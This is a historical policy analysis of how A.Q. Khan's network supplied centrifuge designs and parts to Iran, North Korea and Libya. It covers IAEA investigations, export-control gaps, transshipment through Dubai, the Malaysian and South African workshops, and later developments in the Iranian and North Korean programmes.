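Iran received a second set of P-1 drawings, apparently a duplicate of the first, and components for 500 centrifuges in two shipments. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) reports that a former AEOI official dated the shipments to March 1994 and July 1996. Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. Albright and Hinderstein write that the machines were ones Pakistan had retired or contractors had made for the network.

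Many of the parts were of poor quality. In 1997 the network sent new bellows, a flexible component, to replace bad ones. Iran held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and Iranian officials say that those from 1996 onwards dealt with faulty parts and technical questions. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network handed over a full set of general drawings for the P-2 as compensation. Key members of the network later confirmed this.

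Albright and Hinderstein estimate that in a year, 500 P-1 machines could produce about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb, so a single bomb would take about four years if every machine worked. The shipment was too small for a weapons plant, but it gave Iranian engineers hundreds of examples to take apart, test and copy.

### Offers to Iraq, Egypt and Syria

Khan looked for other customers in the Middle East. In late 1990, shortly after Iraq seized Kuwait and the United Nations imposed an embargo, he offered Saddam Hussein's government help with centrifuges and a weapon design. Iraqi officials suspected a sting, because Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample. The Gulf War began in January 1991. When IAEA inspectors discovered the offer in the mid-1990s, the Iraqis said they had received nothing.

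Egypt apparently turned the network down. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Khan's middlemen made Syria an offer but never supplied anything. Albright and Hinderstein thought this finding still needed checking. The evidence for Egypt and Syria is thinner than for Iraq, where inspectors could question the officials involved.

Export controls had little to do with these failures. Iraq hesitated because it distrusted the seller, a common problem in an illegal market, where buyers cannot check a seller's references.

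### Open orders that failed

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran's AEOI openly signed nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion with French, German, British and American suppliers. The contracts went unfulfilled after the revolution. The new government cancelled the nuclear programme, then restarted it in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

Iranian officials told the IAEA that in the mid-1980s they had tried to complete the unfinished power station at Bushehr with companies from Argentina, France, Germany and Spain, and had sought research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. None of these efforts succeeded. The role of American pressure in that decade is hard to establish, because Iran was also fighting a long war with Iraq, which would have put off many suppliers by itself.

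The American role is much clearer in the 1990s, when the United States persuaded one government after another not to sell Iran anything it could use to enrich uranium or make plutonium. In February 1992, under pressure from the United States and Israel, Argentina stopped the shipment of a small reactor that was part of an $18 million contract with the state-owned company INVAP. Iran's nuclear chief protested that the reactor was for training engineers and making medical equipment, according to JTA's *Iran charges Argentina failed to fulfill nuclear reactor deal*.

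China had agreed to build a plant at Esfahan to convert uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. By late 1996, China's nuclear dealings with Iran and Pakistan were the main obstacle to a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, and the contract for the plant ended in 1997. Iran kept the engineering designs and built the plant itself.

Russia agreed in 1995 to finish the reactor at Bushehr, and that project went ahead. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia* records that the Russian nuclear ministry also arranged to supply centrifuge enrichment equipment but later cancelled the deal. The United States had pressed Moscow to drop it.

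### Refusals or a weapons option?

Iranian officials told the IAEA that they turned to the black market in the mid-1980s because, apart from Chinese help with conversion, they could not obtain fuel-cycle technology any other way. Sahimi (2014) argues that Iran was open at first. In 1983 it asked the IAEA for help with a pilot plant to make uranium hexafluoride, which a government planning to deceive the inspectors would be unlikely to do. On this account, the order of events fits displacement well, since Iran bought in secret after its open attempts had failed.

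But the IAEA later learned that Iran had begun making small amounts of uranium compounds in unreported experiments in 1981, two years before that request. Iran also failed to report about 1.8 tonnes of uranium that it imported in 1991. Iran already had the material in both cases, so a supplier's refusal cannot explain the failures to report.

Iran also hid its work on laser enrichment, another method of separating uranium isotopes, from the IAEA until October 2003. Between 1975 and 1998 it signed contracts for this work with suppliers in Germany, the United States, China and Russia. It obtained working Chinese equipment and set up a pilot plant with Russian help. Iranian officials may have feared that publicity would bring American pressure on these suppliers too, which was reasonable after the Argentine and Chinese cancellations but is a weaker excuse for the secrecy before 1992.

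It is also unclear what Iran wanted the enriched uranium for. In 1987 it had no working power reactor to fuel, though it might have wanted long-term independence from foreign suppliers, having just lost most of them. But Iran also conducted covert plutonium separation experiments between 1988 and 1992, using fuel pellets it had irradiated in its Tehran research reactor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. In 2007 the IAEA declined to draw a conclusion about the original purpose of the enrichment work.

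Iran probably bought from Khan because of the refusals, since no legitimate supplier would deliver a centrifuge plant. The refusals explain much less well why Iran hid its own experiments from inspectors. A wish to keep a weapons option open, perhaps out of fear of Iraq, would better explain that. A draft State Department paper had raised fear of Iraq as a motive as early as 1981.

### How inspectors traced the parts

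In the summer of 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a coalition of dissident groups, revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there. Its officials told the IAEA that they had begun only in 1997 and had used published information, computer simulation and tests without uranium. The agency's centrifuge experts visited Natanz and concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw there by those means alone.

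Inspectors then wanted to see a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran where Iran had assembled centrifuges. Iran refused full access, moved equipment out and renovated part of the building. When inspectors took samples in August 2003, they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Such particles are very hard to clean away, and their isotopes give clues to where the uranium was enriched.

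Iranian officials now had to explain the particles. They said that Iran had not enriched the uranium itself and that the parts had arrived contaminated, which meant the IAEA would want to know where the parts came from. In August, Iran admitted that it had received P-1 drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and in October it gave the agency a fuller account of its purchases. Khan had reportedly written to his Iranian clients urging them to destroy some facilities and to say that their Pakistani contacts were dead.

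The roughly 300 samples that inspectors took at Iranian sites broadly supported Iran's account. Imported components carried both low and highly enriched uranium particles, while parts made in Iran carried mainly low enriched ones. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that by early 2004 inspectors were confident the imported parts had come from Pakistan through Khan's network (*Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*).

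Inspectors identified the likely source of the enriched particles within months of sampling, but took two years to support it with physical evidence. Some results did not fit that source. Kalaye also had many particles enriched to about 36 percent, and information from the main supplier country suggested that not all the highly enriched particles came from there. The IAEA needed comparison samples, which Pakistan was slow to provide. In August 2005 Pakistani technicians went to Vienna to review the agency's finding that weapons-grade particles came from smuggled Pakistani parts, according to Dawn's *Islamabad, IAEA review findings on uranium*.

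### Iran's own purchases and machines

Iran had stopped depending on Khan before inspectors discovered his role. Its engineers first fed uranium into a centrifuge in 1999, by Iran's account, and by 2002 they were testing up to 19 machines. Around the end of the 1990s the AEOI decided to build an enrichment plant and increased its purchases, buying vacuum equipment, maraging steel and high-strength aluminium abroad. It had components made in Iran, mostly in military-industry workshops. The larger of the two Natanz plants was to hold more than 50,000 P-1 machines, a hundred times as many as the network had supplied parts for.

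Iran still needed foreign goods for the P-2 centrifuge. In 2002 the AEOI hired a private company in Tehran to develop the machine. Its owner judged that Iran could not make the steel rotors in Khan's drawings, so he modified the design to use a material Iran could work with. He found most of what he needed in Iran but had to seek the magnets abroad. He obtained 150 and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled.

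IAEA inspectors at first doubted that Iran had left the drawings unused from the mid-1990s until 2002, because the contractor had adapted them so quickly. But in 2007 they said they had no credible evidence of P-2 purchases in those years. By that November, Iran had installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz, in 18 cascades of 164. It has since developed at least four generations and ten models of centrifuge, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a paper from the London defence research institute RUSI. The paper notes that Iran relied heavily on its own illicit purchases, using methods that Khan had refined in the 1970s and 1980s.

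### How much Khan's help mattered

Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. Their view has partial support from the IAEA's experts at Natanz, who rejected Iran's claim to have worked from open sources and simulation alone. The experts were not asked whether Iran could have succeeded with more time, more experiments or another seller.

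Iran's slow progress is weak evidence that the network's help mattered little. Twelve years passed between the first drawings and the first test with uranium, but Iran gave the project only three researchers for the first six years, and a larger team might have used the same drawings much faster. Sceptics can also point to the quality of the goods, since much of Iran's contact with the network concerned defective parts the network had supplied. RUSI also cites research that casts doubt on whether a determined state needs a supplier like Khan at all, especially now that more information is public and more companies make the necessary components.

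The drawings probably helped Iran more than the machines did. They gave Iran a design that Pakistan had already made to work, and Iranian engineers chose it for their first large plant. The 500 sets of parts were too few to fill that plant. For the thousands of centrifuges that came later, Iran needed materials, workshops and years of practice, most of which it acquired without Khan. His network probably saved Iran years at the start, though nobody can say how many, and contributed much less to the later models.

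### The programme after the strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped all enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA could not verify this. A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear facilities. The most intense fighting eased in April, but the war had not ended by mid-November.

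The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 describes an Iranian nuclear programme that inspectors can barely monitor. They have not verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or its 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, since June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The highly enriched uranium is at up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. In June 2026 he described a "widespread impression" that the material was still near Isfahan, though the agency had not verified this.

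Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but Iran has kept them out of its other facilities and rules out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances". That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). The agency says it cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material, but it has not said that one took place.

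The IAEA has never inspected one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or condition.

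## North Korea: sample centrifuges and a programme of its own

Inspectors in Iran could compare dust from imported parts with samples from Pakistan, but nobody has done this in North Korea. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009, and until that year North Korean officials denied having any enrichment programme. The evidence about what Khan sent them therefore comes mostly from statements by Khan and Pakistani officials, all of whom had reason to avoid blame. An American scientist walked through the plant that North Korea built later, so the evidence for it is better.

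### What Khan sent

Pakistan's official account changed several times. In 2002 its ambassador in Washington said that no nuclear material or technology had ever gone to North Korea. In February 2004, the month of Khan's televised confession, President Pervez Musharraf said investigators had found evidence of transfers only to Iran and Libya, according to Squassoni's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006). But in September 2005 he told the New York Times that Khan had exported "probably a dozen" centrifuges to North Korea (Space War, *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang*, 2005). VOA reported the figure from the same interview as "more than a dozen".

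In his memoir of September 2006, Musharraf wrote that he believed Khan had sent North Korea some of Pakistan's most advanced machines. A month later, a senior Pakistani military official told reporters in Washington that P-2 centrifuges had gone there, according to Dawn's *‘Centrifuges smuggled to Dubai’* (2006). RUSI puts the total at around two dozen centrifuges, sent with measurement equipment in about 2000.

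These admissions deserve some weight because they contradicted Pakistan's denials. But they kept the blame on Khan, and the Washington briefing was apparently meant to show that the state had played no part. Pakistan never let outsiders question him, so nobody has checked the number independently.

Other reports differ widely. Squassoni cites a Japanese report that Pakistan exported 2,000 to 3,000 rotors, and a Pakistani official who said that North Korea ordered P-1 components between 1997 and 2000. The difference matters because thousands of rotors would have supplied much of what a plant needed, while a dozen machines could not have produced a significant amount of bomb-grade uranium. American officials thought a dozen would still have let North Korea copy the design.

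### Khan's letters and the missile trade

In a letter to his wife dated 10 December 2003, Khan wrote that a retired Pakistani general "took $3 million through me from the North Koreans" and asked him to supply drawings and machines. According to The National's *Pakistan's father of the atomic bomb criticised military*, Khan also alleged that Benazir Bhutto had asked him, through a general, to give North Korea nuclear information.

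A second letter, dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a secretary of North Korea's ruling party, became public in 2011. Khan had given it to Simon Henderson, a British journalist who had corresponded with him since the early 1980s, according to Henderson's article for The Washington Institute. The writer tells Khan that one Pakistani official has received $3 million and another $500,000 and some jewellery. He asks for "the agreed documents, components, etc." to be sent to North Korea on the return flight of the aircraft that was delivering missile components, according to The Hindu.

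Pakistani officials call the letter a fake. Henderson said he did not have the resources to verify it, according to DW's *Nuclear conspiracy*. The $3 million matches the sum in the letter to Khan's wife, but that is weak corroboration because both papers came from Khan. Khan also changed his story, saying in later interviews that Musharraf had sent him to North Korea in 1999 to buy missiles during fighting with India, according to Arab News' *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery*. He admitted to two visits in all, but Squassoni reports 13. Arms Control Wonk (2010) criticised newspapers for trusting Khan in stories based on his papers.

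The evidence for the missile trade is much stronger. Pakistani officials went to see a prototype of North Korea's No Dong missile in 1992. Khan's laboratory based its Ghauri missile on the No Dong and tested it in April 1998. Early that year, intelligence agencies observed about nine flights a month from North Korea to Pakistan. Khan therefore had the contacts, the goods and probably the aircraft to send centrifuges to North Korea.

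Many analysts infer that Pakistan bartered enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. Pakistan was short of foreign currency by the mid-1990s, when it probably had to pay for the missiles. A barter is plausible, but nobody has published its terms. The 1998 letter, if genuine, does not fit this explanation very well, because it describes North Korea paying cash for nuclear goods. If North Korea was already owed centrifuges for its missiles, it should not have needed to bribe anyone for them, unless the officers were holding up delivery. In 2000 Pakistani investigators reportedly found large deposits in the bank accounts of Khan's scientists, which suggests private sales. Khan could have sold privately under cover of a missile deal that his government had approved.

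In March 2003 the American government imposed sanctions on Khan's laboratory for its missile trade with North Korea, but told Congress that the facts about a possible nuclear transfer did not warrant sanctions. At the time it wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism, so its decision does not reliably show how strong the evidence was.

### An agreement about plutonium

North Korea could already produce plutonium using a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. It froze that work under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States. In return, an international consortium was to build it two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material.

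The agreement did not directly address enrichment. North Korea had promised South Korea in 1992 that it would have no enrichment plants, but the two governments made little progress in carrying out that promise. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later recalled telling senators that if North Korea cheated, it would probably do so with centrifuges. He said the negotiators left the gap because "we did not think it was negotiable". They relied on intelligence agencies to catch any cheating.

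So North Korea had a reason, largely unrelated to suppliers, to hide enrichment. Open work on centrifuges would have endangered the reactors it had been promised, while a secret plant would be hard for satellites to find and offered a second route to a bomb. The dates mostly fit this explanation, since the CIA concluded that the centrifuge programme began in 2000 and the reported orders for P-1 parts started in 1997, both well after the freeze.

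But North Korea was interested in enrichment before the Agreed Framework, which at most made that interest more urgent. In 1987 the West German company Leybold reportedly supplied it with a small annealing furnace, which has many industrial uses but can also help in making centrifuge rotors. American intelligence officials believed that Leybold technicians had also passed on information, and one or two of them were in North Korea in 1989.

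The way the secrecy ended also suggests that diplomacy was a reason for it. The agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and North Korea left the NPT the following year. But its diplomats kept denying the programme throughout the six-party talks, the negotiations that followed with the United States and four neighbouring countries. In April 2009 North Korea abandoned those talks and expelled the inspectors. In September it told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. Suppliers were no more willing to sell to it than before, but it had left the talks in which its diplomats had been denying the programme.

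Fear of attack may also have motivated the secrecy. Squassoni points out that a hidden plant is less exposed to military strikes, so North Korea had a reason to hide one with or without an agreement.

### Buying for a plant

Supplier controls help explain how North Korea bought its materials. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the country had begun seeking centrifuge materials "in large quantities" in 2001. Its buyers reportedly tried to get them from China, Japan, Russia and Europe as well as Pakistan. Their search for high-strength aluminium was one of the signs that alerted the United States.

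In April 2003 European authorities intercepted aluminium tubes that a German dealer had shipped from Hamburg. The shipping papers listed a Chinese aircraft company as the customer, but German investigators concluded that the tubes were for North Korea's centrifuges. By then no German official would knowingly have licensed such a sale, so the buyers needed a false customer to get the tubes, and would also have wanted one to keep the programme secret.

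American analysts had trouble making forecasts from these purchases. The CIA thought in 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade, but it did not know where the plant was. When Squassoni wrote in 2006, few observers believed that such a plant was operating.

### Two thousand machines at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials showed a centrifuge hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he had expected a few small cascades. He saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat lines through an observation window, and a control room modern enough for an American plant. When he visited the same building in February 2008, it housed equipment for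 making reactor fuel rods.

Most of the other details came from Hecker's hosts. They told him that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, that North Korea had made every component itself, and that the machines were already enriching uranium for a small power reactor. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running. When he asked how they made the rotors and bearings, they gave no concrete answer.

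The chief process engineer said the machines were not P-1s and their rotors contained iron. Hecker concluded from this that the machines were most likely P-2s. The engineer also said his colleagues had modelled them on centrifuges in Japan and at Almelo, the Dutch plant that Khan used to visit. These statements fit the Pakistani accounts of P-2 exports but do not prove them, because Hecker could not look inside a machine.

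Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, argue that if the hosts were telling the truth, North Korea had done better than Iran in less time and with a more advanced centrifuge. North Korea had advantages besides sample centrifuges. Hecker cites evidence that its specialists trained at Khan's laboratory and that its buyers dealt with companies in China.

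The speed of the work worried Hecker. His hosts said they had started building in April 2009, but cascades of that size usually take much longer to bring into operation, so the engineers had probably practised somewhere else. Hecker calculated that the hall could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if the engineers rearranged the cascades, roughly enough for one or two bombs. He was more concerned that a plant of the same size or larger, already set up for weapons material, might exist at another site. The only limit he could see on building more was the supply of special materials and parts, such as maraging steel, magnets and frequency converters. Outsiders knew little about which of these North Korea could make for itself.

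### The plants since 2024

North Korea has since built more enrichment plants and has published some of the evidence itself. Construction of a second plant at Yongbyon began in December 2024, and the outer shell was complete by May 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon* (2026). In June 2025 Grossi said only that the new building resembled Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang (UN News, 2025). A year later state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges. IAEA analysts identified the building by matching the photographs with satellite images taken during its construction.

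The photographs show cascades on two floors, and the IAEA estimates that the building could hold up to 28, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. An annex at Kangson seems to have started operating in January 2026. Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November that builders had put up an extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports his statement and adds that a South Korean minister counted four working enrichment sites in 2025.

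The new plant's output is much harder to judge than its construction because the IAEA does not know how many cascades are complete or how much they run. A 2025 analysis by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies estimated that the plant has 4,592 centrifuges in 28 cascades and could make about 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for three or four warheads, according to Infobae's *Corea del Norte construyó una nueva planta de enriquecimiento de uranio* (2026). That is 164 centrifuges per cascade, the same number Iran used at Natanz. The figures Hecker heard in 2010 imply cascades about twice as large, so the estimated total could be substantially wrong if North Korea has kept its earlier arrangement.

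Estimates of the arsenal vary even more. In April 2026 Grossi spoke of a few dozen warheads, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026). In August Donald Trump said 57, and a day later South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120, citing private research institutes. North Korea is also making plutonium again, so even an accurate warhead count would not show how much uranium it has enriched.

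### North Korea as a supplier

North Korea appears to have sold nuclear technology already, which is the best evidence that it might do so again. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that American intelligence officials later described as a reactor, built with North Korean help and similar to the one at Yongbyon. Syria denied this. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, but the evidence of North Korea's involvement still comes mostly from intelligence that the American and Israeli governments chose to release.

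That type of reactor makes plutonium, so the Syrian sale does not show that North Korea would export centrifuges. RUSI also says North Korea supplied uranium hexafluoride that reached Libya through Khan's network, though its origin is disputed. The paper argues that North Korea's leaders would have to approve any new sale, because their system leaves little room for a rogue seller such as Khan. They might sell for money, using the networks that already buy for their own programmes, much as Khan did.

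North Korea is still filling new enrichment halls at home, so selling a complete plant would take centrifuges it could use itself, and these would be harder to replace if it has to import some of the parts. It could supply drawings and a few sample machines with little sacrifice, and by Musharraf's account that is about as much as Khan gave North Korea.

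## Libya: an order for a complete plant

In 2000 Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant from Khan, far more than drawings and a few sample machines. Albright and Hinderstein point out that normally only governments or large companies in industrial countries can obtain such a plant. In December 2003, two months after a ship carrying some of the parts was seized, Libya renounced its weapons programme and opened its sites to inspectors. Outsiders therefore know more about this sale than about those to Iran and North Korea.

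Libya's first account was incomplete. Its officials gave the IAEA a four-page timeline that dated their first dealings with Khan's network to 1995. In early 2007, members of the network told the agency about earlier contacts, and Libya then admitted to meetings going back to 1984. In *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Crail sees no sign in these omissions that Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability.

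The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) gives the corrected history. The agency calls a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings if it had enough information to confirm the statement, and "not inconsistent" if it did not but knew of no credible evidence against it. It judged Libya's account of its early dealings with Khan only "not inconsistent". Libyan officials could produce few documents from those years and blamed the loss on repeated reorganisations of the programme.

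### Open requests and a refused offer

Libya's nuclear programme began openly. The Soviet Union built it a research reactor, which started up in 1981, and between 1978 and 1981 Libya bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. It looked abroad for a plant to convert the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride gas. In 1982 it asked the IAEA for help, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004). The agency did not provide this help, though it later ran a small training project in the relevant chemistry. Negotiations with a Western European company and with a nuclear-weapon state also failed to produce a plant. Libya then ordered conversion modules from a Japanese company through an intermediary. They began to arrive in 1986, but without the equipment for making the gas.

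Other work was hidden from the start. In the early 1980s a European expert began helping Libyan technicians design a centrifuge. He stayed until 1992, but they never got a centrifuge to work. The intermediary in the Japanese order also supplied designs for a pilot plant to extract plutonium. The engineers who drew them in 1986 knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they did not know who the customer was. Libya has since confirmed that from the mid-1980s it was aiming for nuclear weapons.

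So Libya was secretly developing centrifuges while foreign suppliers were still discussing conversion plants with it. The suppliers' eventual refusals may have pushed Libya towards intermediaries for some equipment, but they cannot explain why it kept the centrifuge work secret.

Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984, described the ways of obtaining nuclear material and what each would require, and offered to sell centrifuge technology. By Libya's account, the official judged that the country had neither the people nor the industry for it, and the government turned the offer down. The offer suggests that Khan was looking for foreign customers three years before the network's first sale to Iran, and probably before Pakistan had retired machines to sell.

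### The 1991 deal and the goods left in Dubai

Khan met another senior Libyan official several times between late 1989 and January 1991, and they agreed on a sale of P-1 technology. Libya received some drawings and components that January, but no complete machines. In February it set up a scientific committee to evaluate them. Officials concluded that Khan's information was not worth what they had paid.

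In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya says this was the main reason it never carried out the 1991 agreement. Much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it. According to the IAEA, the network shipped some of it to Iran in the mid-1990s.

Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, met Khan in the 1980s while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. He told Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to forward two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which went in two briefcases to the flat where Khan stayed on visits to Dubai. The police published Tahir's statements in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (Royal Malaysia Police, 2004).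 Tahir said these containers came from Pakistan, so Iran probably received a mixture of stored Libyan goods and retired Pakistani machines.

The embargo therefore delayed Libya's secret programme and helped to supply another, though it is doubtful how much it delayed Libya's. The network delivered centrifuges to Libya in 1997, before the UN suspended the embargo in 1999. Libya's complaint about the value of Khan's information also suggests that officials had lost some enthusiasm before the embargo began.

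### Twenty machines, then ten thousand

Libya decided in July 1995 to revive its nuclear work and contacted the network again. Tahir recalled that two Libyans asked Khan for centrifuges at a meeting in Istanbul in 1997, and that later meetings took place in Casablanca and Dubai. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 machines and components for 200 more. (IAEA papers on Libya call the P-1 and P-2 the L-1 and L-2.) Some of this equipment was second-hand, including at least one casing that had been in service until 1987 in the country that supplied it. The IAEA later used samples from Pakistan to confirm that traces of enriched uranium on the Libyan equipment had come from abroad.

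In September 2000 two P-2 centrifuges arrived as samples, one of them unfit for use with uranium gas, according to Dawn. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the order to 10,000, together with the vacuum equipment, piping, drive systems and everything else a plant needs. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year.

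They also put the number of different components in each centrifuge at roughly a hundred. Ten thousand machines would therefore need about a million parts, not counting spares or the equipment that connects the machines. Pakistan's order for only 6,200 steel tubes had drawn warnings from a Dutch ministry. Nobody could have ordered a million centrifuge parts from one manufacturer without revealing their purpose.

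### The workshops

According to the IAEA, the network's work involved companies and other entities in 13 countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. About half a dozen workshops did most of the manufacturing. Khan's associates chose each one because it had the materials and machinery needed for a particular component.

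The best documented is Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in the Malaysian town of Shah Alam. Its parent company, Scomi Group, served the oil industry. SCOPE had a permanent staff of about 30 when Tahir offered it an order in 2001, supposedly for oil and gas parts for Dubai. The company hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant, on Tahir's recommendation in April 2002. Whenever the staff finished a component, Tinner took back his drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

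SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Albright and Hinderstein credit it with 15 percent of all the parts intended for Libya. That figure is plausible, because one part of each type for 10,000 machines would come to 140,000 parts out of a million. But SCOPE's parts were simple aluminium ones that do not rotate. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the exchange rate then.

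Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. The police showed photographs of the parts to specialists at the country's nuclear licensing board, who said the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices. The factory had bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades that the police said were not controlled. Malaysian law did not control the finished components either.

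The police were not well placed to be impartial. They relied heavily on Tahir, who had reason to protect his business partners, and the prime minister's son had a stake in Scomi Group, according to the Taipei Times (2008). The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) identifies a Malaysian affiliated with SCOPE as one of the people in charge of buying the aluminium, alongside Tinner. This shows that Tinner did not handle the buying alone, but not that anyone else knew its purpose. Albright and Hinderstein, who had no stake in the matter, also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of it.

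Dawn reported that aluminium rotors for the P-1 sets also came from Malaysia. The police say that SCOPE could not make rotating parts, and it had no production facility until 2001, four years after those sets reached Libya. But someone in the network was supplying such parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (August 2004) reports that in June 2004 investigators found cylinders for P-1 rotors in shipments from a foreign supplier.

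Workshops in Turkey imported smaller parts from Europe and elsewhere and assembled them into motors, power supplies and ring magnets. Tahir said he had planned to have his own components made there too before he turned to SCOPE.

A South African company, Tradefin Engineering, took on the harder job of building the system that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and withdraws it. Workers tested the system, took it apart and packed it into shipping containers. It weighed 200 tons, and the head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office valued it at about $33 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Tradefin also tried and failed to make steel rotors, the hardest part of the P-2 centrifuge to produce. Johan Meyer, who ran the firm, admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for enrichment.

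The network also sold Libya a workshop, code-named 1001, with machine tools from Spain and Italy. The original plan was to make replacements and extra centrifuges there once the first 10,000 had arrived. According to Tahir, however, the workshop was meant to make components that Libya could not get from abroad. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya may have changed its plan and decided to make components itself. The failure in South Africa would have given it a good reason.

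### Dubai and the trust between NSG members

Most of the goods that inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once. A workshop typically shipped its parts there under a false end-user certificate, and Tahir's associates repackaged them and sent them on to Libya. The free zone imposed few meaningful controls on goods in transit, and Dubai was a believable destination for oil and gas equipment. SCOPE's papers show only deliveries to Dubai. One consignment was addressed to one Dubai company but went to another on Tinner's instructions.

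This arrangement hid both the buyer and the manufacturer. The manufacturer received an order from a trading company in a busy port, while an intelligence service watching Libya saw crates arriving from Dubai rather than from a machine shop in Malaysia.

Eight of the 13 countries belonged to the NSG, including Turkey and South Africa. Membership in some ways made such sales easier, although it was supposed to make them harder. Albright and Hinderstein explain that companies in member countries could import from other members with essentially no check on how they would use the goods. A European official looking at an order from Turkey had some reason not to worry, since the Turkish government had promised to apply the same export rules. The exporting government then relied on Turkey to check the finished product when it left the country, but neither Turkey nor South Africa enforced its rules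 well enough to provide that safeguard.

Malaysia, by contrast, was useful because it was outside the NSG, had weak export laws and a capable engineering industry, and few people there knew what centrifuge parts looked like. The network still imported materials and tools from countries with strict rules, but used them to make centrifuge parts in places where officials were unlikely to ask about the finished product.

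Export controls probably influenced where the work took place. By 2001 a European firm would have had far more trouble selling centrifuge parts than Van Doorne had in 1976, and a small factory in Shah Alam with no nuclear experience would not otherwise have been an obvious choice. Cost may also have mattered, and Tahir knew Malaysia because his wife was Malaysian.

### How close Libya came

US energy secretary Spencer Abraham and other American officials said in March 2004 that one more large shipment would have given Libya everything it needed to begin building bombs soon, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Albright and Hinderstein were more cautious and thought Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years if it had persisted and nobody had exposed the network. The IAEA's inventory suggests a much less advanced program.

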